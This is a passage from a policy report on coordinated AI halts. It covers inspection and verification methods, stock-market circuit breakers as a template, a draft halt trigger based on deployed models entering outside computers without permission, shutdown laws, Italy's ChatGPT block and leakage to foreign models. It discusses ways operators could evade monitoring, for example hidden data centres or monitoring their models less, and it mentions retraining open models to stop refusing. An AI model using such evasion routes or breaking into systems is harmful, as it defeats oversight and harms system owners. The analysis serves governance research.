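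Limited versions of these features already exist on some AI chips, but Baker and colleagues doubt these versions would withstand a determined state. Attaching separate monitoring devices to existing chips would avoid some of these problems but require millions of them if every chip needed one.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a hidden system that no sensor can detect. Governments can already offer them rewards, asylum and confidential ways to report. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who received $83 million from the US Securities and Exchange Commission after exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. A state may stop its employees from making contact, so inspectors could also insist on meeting them regularly in person.

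Whistleblowers are also more likely to expose training than inference, because training tends to involve more people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. A secret service that ran an existing model might need only ten people, which would cut the chance to about 10%. The operator could reduce that chance further by choosing loyal staff. As AI takes over more of the work of running data centres, even fewer people may be able to report violations.

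### How the methods fit together

Baker and colleagues group the stronger methods into six layers: security features in chips, network monitors, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement because an operator can get around them. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 87.5%.

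That calculation assumes all three can detect the same violation. But an operator will cheat where detection is least likely, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres may encourage it to use a hidden one. For small-scale inference, Baker and colleagues expect only two of the six layers, on-chip features and network monitors, to have much chance of working. Those two are also among the least ready, and both require access to the chips or their connections, so neither would work at a site that inspectors have not found.

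### What inspectors would learn

Fear of spying held up the nuclear test talks, and the secrets in AI data centres are easier to steal. A stolen copy of a model's weights would give a rival much of what the developer had spent billions to create. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, concludes that states have to balance openness against secrecy and may tolerate more intrusion if they think the danger is greater.

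Several proposals limit what inspectors can learn. Cankaya and colleagues would give them hashes instead of the traffic itself. Baker and colleagues suggest a jointly guarded computing centre, where the inspecting side provides the machines and the inspected side controls everything that leaves. The inspectors could run a test on a secret model and learn only whether it passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a related method with Anthropic, using hardware that hides each side's data from the other. A rival state would need much stronger guarantees, since it could not trust equipment designed by the other side.

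Simple claims are the easiest to verify without exposing secrets. Inspectors can confirm that a building has no power without learning what its computers hold. But to verify that a rival has stopped using AI to choose targets, a person or a program has to examine the requests sent to its AI systems. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out banned training but not enough to see which tasks a data centre performs. That access would not let them verify a promise about how AI is used.

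Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can enter them without seeing anything else. That would help inspectors check commercial services, but not an army's own targeting system. Anthropic could not see what the US military was asking Claude to do, and a foreign inspector is unlikely to get more access than the supplier had. A state that wants to prove it has stood down its military AI may therefore have to disconnect whole computer rooms and show them to its rival.

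## Using stock-market trading halts as a model for a common trigger

Even if AI companies could check that their rivals had stopped, they would still have to agree on when to stop. American stock exchanges settled a similar question in 1988 with a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading on all of them once prices fall by an amount fixed in advance. The exchanges compete for the same trades, so one that halted alone could lose business to the others. When they all halt together, none can take trade from another, and each loses only the fees it would have earned during the halt. A 15-minute halt takes up less than 4% of the trading day, and traders can still place many of their orders afterwards.

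### The 1987 crash and the American rule

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6%. President Reagan appointed a task force under the banker Nicholas Brady to find out why. Its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) concluded that shares, options and index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) were really one market, and that trouble in one part spread to the others. For example, when the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system clogged up, traders who normally bought futures and sold the matching shares could no longer do so. Without those buyers, futures fell further and pulled shares down.

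Trading had partly halted anyway because computers were overloaded, telephone lines were jammed and dealers stopped responding. The task force preferred planned, coordinated halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A planned halt would give traders time to settle their debts, confirm that everyone was solvent and find new buyers.

The first rule halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. Robert Kirby, a member of Brady's group, thought this too cautious. He told the Los Angeles Times (*‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*) that he would rather start with 15-minute halts after falls of 100 points, so that halts became routine.

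The triggers were set in points, so they also went out of date as share prices rose. A fall of 250 points was about 12% in 1988 but only 4.5% by 1996. The exchanges raised the triggers in 1997, but the breaker's first halt came that October after a fall of 4.5%, which the industry thought too small to justify a halt. The exchanges then switched to percentages. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) gives this history. It is the order in which the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), made today's rule permanent.

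NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains the current rule, which works as follows:

1. Each day's triggers depend on the previous day's closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If it closed at 6,000, the triggers are 5,580 (a 7% fall), 5,220 (13%) and 4,800 (20%).
2. If the index falls 7% between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., all US stock and options exchanges halt for at least 15 minutes.
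3. If it falls 13% in the same hours, they halt for at least another 15 minutes. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.
4. If it falls 20% at any time, trading ends for the day.

After a 15-minute halt, each share's main exchange holds an auction, collecting buy and sell orders and reopening trading at the single price that best matches them. S&P 500 futures resume trading five minutes before shares can, which gives traders an idea of what prices to expect. After a 20% fall, trading stops until the exchanges open at their usual time the next day.

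### What a partial halt did on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading because it then required a 10% fall. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered it, because the crash began at 2:32 p.m. and that threshold did not apply after 2:30. Without a market-wide halt, exchanges and trading firms stopped or slowed trading under their own separate rules.

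The trouble began in the main S&P 500 futures contract, where one large investor was selling 75,000 contracts. By about 2:45 p.m., offers to buy had almost vanished, and the Chicago exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then stabilised and began to recover, so the pause seems to have helped stop the fall. FIA's *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before.

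Shares kept trading during those five seconds. While the futures recovered, hundreds of shares and funds collapsed, some to a penny. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in shares whose prices moved too quickly, but other exchanges kept trading the same shares. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators at first suspected this mismatch had made the fall worse.

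Their later inquiry gave less support to that idea. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes SEC staff's interviews with trading firms, which said that New York's slowdowns had worried them but had not stopped them from trading. Many said they had withdrawn because prices were moving so fast that they doubted their data, or because they had reached their own risk limits. They stopped at different times, leaving too few buyers for those who were still selling. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people cannot see.

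A firm that had kept buying could have made a lot of money. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, then rose more than 25% in five minutes. In the two-operator model, this profit is *a*, the gain from running while others stop. Many firms stopped anyway because they feared that their data were wrong and that they would lose money. An AI company might also stop alone if it thought a fault would mainly hurt itself. It would have less reason to stop if the fault mainly hurt outsiders.

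WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* reports that the New York Stock Exchange's slowdown mechanism had long been a selling point with investors and listed companies. A brief halt that protects customers may therefore win business even if rivals don't match it, but a long withdrawal of an AI model is less likely to.

Regulators responded by making the halts uniform. From June 2010, if a share moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The exchanges later replaced these halts with limits on how far a share's price could move before trading paused. In 2012, they also lowered the market-wide triggers to today's levels.

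### The four halts of March 2020

The new triggers went unused until the COVID-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in less than two weeks. The table uses times and prices from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and their advisers.

| Date | Start of the halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
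| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The rule worked as a way of making competitors stop together. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time each day. About 5,000 options trades were made after the halts began, and the exchanges cancelled them. Every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

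It is less clear whether the halts calmed investors. The Working Group thought they did, because prices became steadier afterwards. The SEC found that evidence inconclusive, because three halts came within minutes of the opening, leaving little earlier trading to compare, and prices normally become steadier after the opening. But the SEC found no sign that the halts had harmed the market. A halt can interrupt a panic without removing the bad news that caused it, and Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT Sloan, asked whether it was necessary to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock".

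### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China's first market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From the start of January 2016, a 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. Within minutes of trading resuming, the index reached the 7% trigger. On 7 January, the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

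The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges had halted trading together, so competition between them was not the problem. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. It also discusses a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as the index approaches a trigger because they fear being unable to sell later. The Chinese triggers were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do it immediately.

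*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. An investor who has bought shares with borrowed money can normally sell a few at a time as prices fall. A halt prevents this, so it is safer to sell some before the trigger. Those sales push the price down and make a halt more likely, which gives other investors a reason to sell too. In the model, prices swing more sharply as the market nears the trigger, which makes the market more likely to reach it.

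A simple random walk shows how large this effect could be. If an index is *x* percentage points above the trigger and its typical movement in the time left is *m* points, then:

chance of a halt = 2 × Φ(−x / m)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If x and m are both 1, the chance is about 32%. If nervous selling doubles the typical movement, the chance rises to about 62%, even though no new information has arrived.

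Chen and colleagues also found evidence for the effect in real trading. In *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), they studied shares approaching their own daily price ceilings. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of triggering a halt. But the result comes from a small group of shares during a market collapse.

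The evidence from March 2020 points against a magnet effect. The Working Group noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without continuing to 7%. On the four days with halts, the index later fell further than 7%. The group took this as a sign that the market was finding its own level and was not particularly tied to the triggers. These later falls are weak evidence about the 7% trigger, because a magnet effect should appear before a halt. On 16 March, the index also came within one percentage point of the 13% trigger. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) is more relevant, as it found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The exchanges the WFE represents have an interest in defending their rule, but the finding is plausible because American traders knew that the first halt would last about 15 minutes and that the next trigger was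 another six percentage points away.

Rule-makers can therefore reduce the magnet effect by keeping the first halt short and setting the triggers well apart. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also suggests basing the trigger on how violently prices are moving instead of how far they have fallen, which its model predicts would weaken the effect.

### A draft circuit breaker for AI

Several AI proposals already contain parts of a circuit breaker. *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett's scheme described earlier, has a common trigger. In its June proposal, Anthropic asks the industry to agree on a brake "before it needs one", as The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* puts it. Both proposals would pause development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, also covers deployment and outlines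 the technical measures governments would need for a coordinated halt.

The draft below applies the stock-market rule to deployed models. It starts with AI agents because they can quickly damage other people's systems. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Confirmed cases of a deployed model entering an outside computer without permission |
| First trigger | Three cases in one calendar week, involving at least two companies' models |
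| First halt | All covered models lose web access and the ability to run programs for 48 hours |
| Second trigger | Three more cases within 30 days of the restart |
| Second halt | All covered models stop serving everyone except listed essential users for seven days |
| Body that declares a halt | An incident office, staffed day and night, that confirms cases but cannot waive a halt |
| Systems covered | Every model above a set score on a test of hacking ability, including open-weight models hosted by cloud companies |
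| Restart test | Outside testers recreate the incidents in 1,000 simulated tasks; models that pass return at the same hour |

The incident office decides only whether a case is real. If it could also decide whether a halt was worthwhile, companies would lobby it each time. The first halt leaves written answers available, so most customers could keep working. A company whose model failed the restart test would face a competitive penalty, because it would stay offline while rivals returned. That would give it a reason to fix the fault, but also to pressure the testers.

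The trigger has to allow for coincidences. Suppose ten companies each average two such cases a year, with no common cause. A trigger of two cases a week would halt the industry about three times a year by chance, and a trigger of three would do so about once every three years. The companies would need to review these numbers as AI use grows, or the trigger would become too sensitive, as the 250-point rule did.

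### How well the comparison holds

Traders can watch the S&P 500 move second by second, and because the index combines 500 prices, it is hard for one error or one trader to cause a halt. The Working Group rejected using a single traded product because it would lack this protection. In December 2020, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 jumped from about $365 to $378 and fell most of the way back in less than a second. AI has no measure of danger comparable to the index. A count of three incidents is more like the single fund, because a criminal or hostile state could stage three break-ins far more cheaply than it could push down the whole US stock market.

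Companies would also supply much of the evidence. An exchange cannot conceal a 7% fall, but an AI company might be the only party that knows about an incident. If a common fault tripled the number of cases in the example to 60 a year, the trigger would typically take about nine weeks to activate. If companies reported only half of those cases, it would take almost a year. Penalties for concealment and reports from victims would help, but a company could still avoid finding incidents by monitoring its models less closely.

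The magnet effect could take a different form with AI. After two cases in a week, customers might rush to finish jobs that need agents and supervise them less than usual, which could cause the third case. The incident office could keep the count confidential to prevent a rush, but customers would then have no warning, and a company that knew about its own case would still have an advantage over the others.

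Restarting AI models is also harder than reopening a stock market. An auction can quickly set a price at which people will trade, but 1,000 test runs without a failure cannot establish that a model is safe. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures if customers give the model a million similar tasks a week. Traders can check their positions in minutes, while engineers may need weeks to find a fault, so whoever applies the rule would often have to choose between extending the halt and restarting a model that nobody yet understands. However, an AI halt prevents the halted models from doing further harm, whereas a stock-market halt doesn't change the bad news that prompted it.

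American exchanges also have overlapping regulators, since the SEC oversees shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees futures. Brady's group wanted one agency to coordinate them. A common rule was possible because the exchanges were all subject to US law. AI providers operate under many governments, and somebody would need the legal power to order each provider to halt.

Traders are used to exchanges closing every night and weekend, but hospitals work around the clock. The draft exempts essential users from the second halt, but those users would keep running the suspect models, and other customers would press for exemptions too. Some of them could manage with a tested fallback model instead. Exchanges and their largest members practise their halts every year, and AI companies could do the same by switching off agents' tools for an announced hour. An army at war would probably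 refuse to let an outside office switch off its AI, particularly if an enemy could stage incidents to trigger a halt.

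## Ordering a whole industry to stop and limiting the move to foreign providers

A government can order every AI company in its territory to stop at the same hour, which companies struggle to arrange through voluntary promises. No company then loses customers to a domestic rival, and because each is obeying an order, none needs an agreement that might break competition law. Contracts are also less of an obstacle. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's guide for British businesses, quotes standard terms that let Anthropic suspend its service without liability if the law prohibits providing it.

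An order that reaches every close rival removes most of the competitive penalty without any negotiation. Much of the penalty could remain if a close rival is abroad or if customers can download a comparable open-weight model, and some of the danger would move with the customers who switch. The share of suspended use that moves to providers outside the suspension is called leakage.

### Powers to switch off a model

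| Power | What it can switch off | Speed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control order | Foreigners' access to a named model | Hours | The government used it in June |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A general-purpose model's availability in the EU | No deadline | In force |
| European data-protection law | A service that misuses personal data | About a day | Italy used it in 2023 |
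| British "kill switch" amendment | Data centres and the AI systems they run | Immediate, once ministers have made regulations | The government opposes it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI and systems with "precursor" traits | Only after Congress passes it | Bill introduced in September |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Nothing | None | California's is in force; the others start in 2027 |

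The American power has worked fastest, but it is poorly suited to a general shutdown. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the June directive barred only foreign nationals, although Anthropic had to cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If they check it, a similar order might leave every American user connected. To stop a whole industry, the Commerce Department would have to write to each company or issue a general rule. American export rules also generally exempt technology that its owner has already published, so they would not cover most open-weight models.

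The EU's power is broader but probably slower. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". Before it requests measures to reduce a risk, it must evaluate the model and find serious concern about a risk to the whole EU. The article doesn't include this condition for withdrawals. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold talks with the provider first, and the Commission can then accept binding promises instead.

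A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the higher limit is 3%, or about 11 days of revenue. If the company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine would equal about 55 days of EU sales, so a longer withdrawal could cost it more than the fine. It would still have to weigh the damage from openly defying its regulator.

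Britain has no comparable power. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed, would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, hold regular drills and complete a review before restarting. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If officials enforced the rules themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel their action or award compensation.

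Under the amendment, a minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that a computer network is already compromised, that an AI system contributed, and that the result could be catastrophic, so alarming test results alone would not be enough. This is narrower than Sobel's description in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), where he says ministers could also act on "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong".

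The British government rejected the idea in September. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson added that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to the BBC's account in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That objection is good if the danger is an attack from abroad, but much weaker if a faulty system in a British data centre is disrupting British hospitals, because switching it off would protect patients even if every foreign copy kept running.

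The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced, would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the ban would reach existing systems. If so, companies would have to withdraw models they already sell. Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which could leave existing products on sale.

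State laws focus on disclosure. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws lets officials suspend a model, so a governor who wanted to do so after an alarming incident report would need another legal basis. California came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to include a shutdown mechanism. The governor vetoed it, as TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* notes.

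A government could also misuse a shutdown power. NEPIC reports that American technology companies want a law with objective criteria, because export controls are open to political pressure. The California ruling in Anthropic's favour gives them some reason to worry. Court review gives some protection, but a company that wins only after the shutdown may already have lost customers.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

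Italy's data-protection authority announced on 31 March 2023 that it was blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block began the next day and ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to them. Because the block was sudden and affected only one country, economists could treat it as a natural experiment.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' output with the change among users in Austria and France over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally in all three countries.

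Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4%. The fall lasted two working days, and output over the next three showed no significant difference. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of hidden entry points to the anonymity network Tor rose by almost 10% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers had probably lost time looking for ways around the block and then returned to work.

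The fall by half is weak evidence, however. The paper's other measures of output showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without a listed organisation. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same authors, replaced the paper a year later. It covered more than 36,000 users over four working days before the block and four after it, and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians closed about a third fewer "issues", which are reported bugs and requests.

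Less experienced users even did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. This may be because ChatGPT often gave wrong answers at the time and beginners spent longer finding the mistakes, or because it distracted them.

In a longer study, *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) did find a general loss. They tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole block and the four weeks after it, and estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%. They argue that a few days are too short to show the effect because programming involves cycles of design, testing and feedback. Their study therefore gives the better estimate of how much productivity programmers lost in a month without ChatGPT in 2023.

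The case is only a rough guide to an industry-wide order today. Italy blocked one service, and programmers could still use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few businesses had rebuilt their work around it. A shutdown now would interrupt software that runs whole tasks by itself, and a company may no longer have staff ready to do them by hand.

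VPNs worked in Italy because ChatGPT was still running elsewhere. If a government makes the developer switch off the model, a VPN can't restore access and users must find a different model. Italy's experience is therefore more relevant to a country that wants to block a foreign service than to the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. Employers may obey a block more reliably than individuals do, since many employers ban VPNs on work computers, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out.

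### When leakage makes an order harmful

Let L be the share of suspended use that moves outside the order, and r the risk of each use there compared with the risk of the suspended model. If the rest of the use stops completely, then:

risk left after the order = L × r

If a share L of use moves to a foreign model that is r times as risky, the remaining risk is L × r times the original, so the order reduces risk only if L × r is below 1. If the foreign model is twice as risky, the order increases risk when more than 50% of use moves abroad.

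| Share that moves (L) | Half as risky (r = 0.5) | Equally risky (r = 1) | Twice as risky (r = 2) | Four times as risky (r = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
| 80% | 40% | 80% | 160% | 320% |

A person who reaches the blocked model through a VPN also counts as leakage, with r equal to 1, so the order would have no effect if everyone did this.

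The formula can mislead if the most dangerous users are the most likely to move. Suppose criminals account for 1% of use and all of them switch to an equally capable foreign model, while 20% of other users do. Total leakage is only about 21%, but the risk from criminals hasn't fallen. For misuse, L should therefore be the share of dangerous use that moves. Leakage can matter much less when the danger is a fault inside one model. If the foreign substitute doesn't have the fault, r may be close to zero, and heavy leakage would do little harm except to the suspended companies.

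Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy, where a carbon tax may push factories and their emissions abroad. They measure this carbon leakage as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. In a 2014 review of 25 studies, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found an average estimate of 14%, or 6% if the country also charged for the carbon in its imports. Mustafa Babiker's 2005 model produced a figure as high as 130%, which would mean that the policy raised world emissions. Because these percentages are calculated from tonnes of carbon, they already account for dirtier factories abroad and correspond to L × r rather than L alone.

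AI leakage would probably be much higher than 14%, because a programmer can switch models in minutes, whereas a steel company needs years to build a plant in another country. A carbon tax also only raises a product's price, while a shutdown order takes the product off the market, so even customers who would have paid more must switch or go without.

### How close the substitutes are

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the best American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November, led open-weight models on one independent index in early December, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Fable 5's slow sales suggested that a model a few months behind is good enough for many customers, so L could be high for ordinary business use.

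The value of r depends on the danger that prompted the order. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%. If Washington suspended American models because criminals were using them to hack, those criminals could download Kimi and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and nobody could cut off their access. Kimi's r could therefore exceed 1 even though it is weaker than the American models.

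If a danger exists only in the newest American models, however, r is near zero and an order can remove most of the risk until an open-weight model acquires the same ability. The order gives the government a few months to find a fix or to prepare hospitals and banks for when the ability becomes widely available.

Users could also get around an industry-wide stop without moving to foreign providers, by running open-weight models from American companies. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The US government could order Amazon to close its own Ergo service, but it could not recall copies that others had already downloaded.

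### Reducing the move to other providers

A government can tell internet and app-store companies to block foreign AI services during a suspension. Most employers would comply, and the block would stop people who make little effort to get around it. Italy's experience suggests that determined individuals would get around it within days. A block also wouldn't stop anyone from using a model they had already downloaded.

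Procurement rules cover fewer users but are easier to enforce. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August that Britain might ban essential services from buying from risky suppliers. The government's proposal, in *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026), would let a minister order an essential operator, on national security grounds, to stop using a supplier's services, wherever the supplier was based. It could keep hospitals and power companies from replacing a suspended American model with a riskier foreign one. It would not apply to most businesses or to the public.

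The minister would also need to know which foreign models were riskier. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government proposed another clause, which would give it broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If a foreign company refused to cooperate, the government could still test any model it could buy or download.

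Limits on cloud computing may do more, because the largest open-weight models need many expensive chips and most users would rent them. Suppose, using invented figures, that an order would push 60% of use to models that are twice as risky, raising total risk by 20%. If domestic cloud companies would have hosted two-thirds of that use and the order forbids them to host it, L falls to 20% and total risk falls to 40% of its original level. Even if half of the blocked users find another route, L is 40% and risk is 80% of its original level. A cloud rule could therefore turn a harmful order into a useful one. The government would have to let cloud companies check which models their customers were running, which raises problems of privacy and trade secrets.

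If allies joined an American order, the same rule would cover more data centres. It would stop few other rival developers, because most of the leading ones are American or Chinese. Companies in Britain, France and Japan, for example, could no longer host a suspended model or rent chips to people who wanted to run it, but Chinese providers still could.

Short orders also limit leakage because a business that moves to a new supplier has to test the new model, change its software and retrain staff. If this costs as much as ten days without AI, the business will probably wait out a one-week order but not a one-month order. But VPNs are so cheap and quick to set up that even a short block gives people a reason to use them. A short order helps only if engineers can fix the fault before it ends, and if governments issue one after another, customers will learn to keep a foreign model ready.

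Foreign governments will prepare as well. After the June order, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, told the House of Lords that access to American models would be restricted again. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the peer also warns against relying on Chinese open models and calls for a British one. NEPIC expects such models to take years to reach large-scale commercial use. If many countries build their own, each will be less exposed to a shutdown ordered in Washington, but customers will have more foreign providers to switch to when any one government orders its industry to stop.
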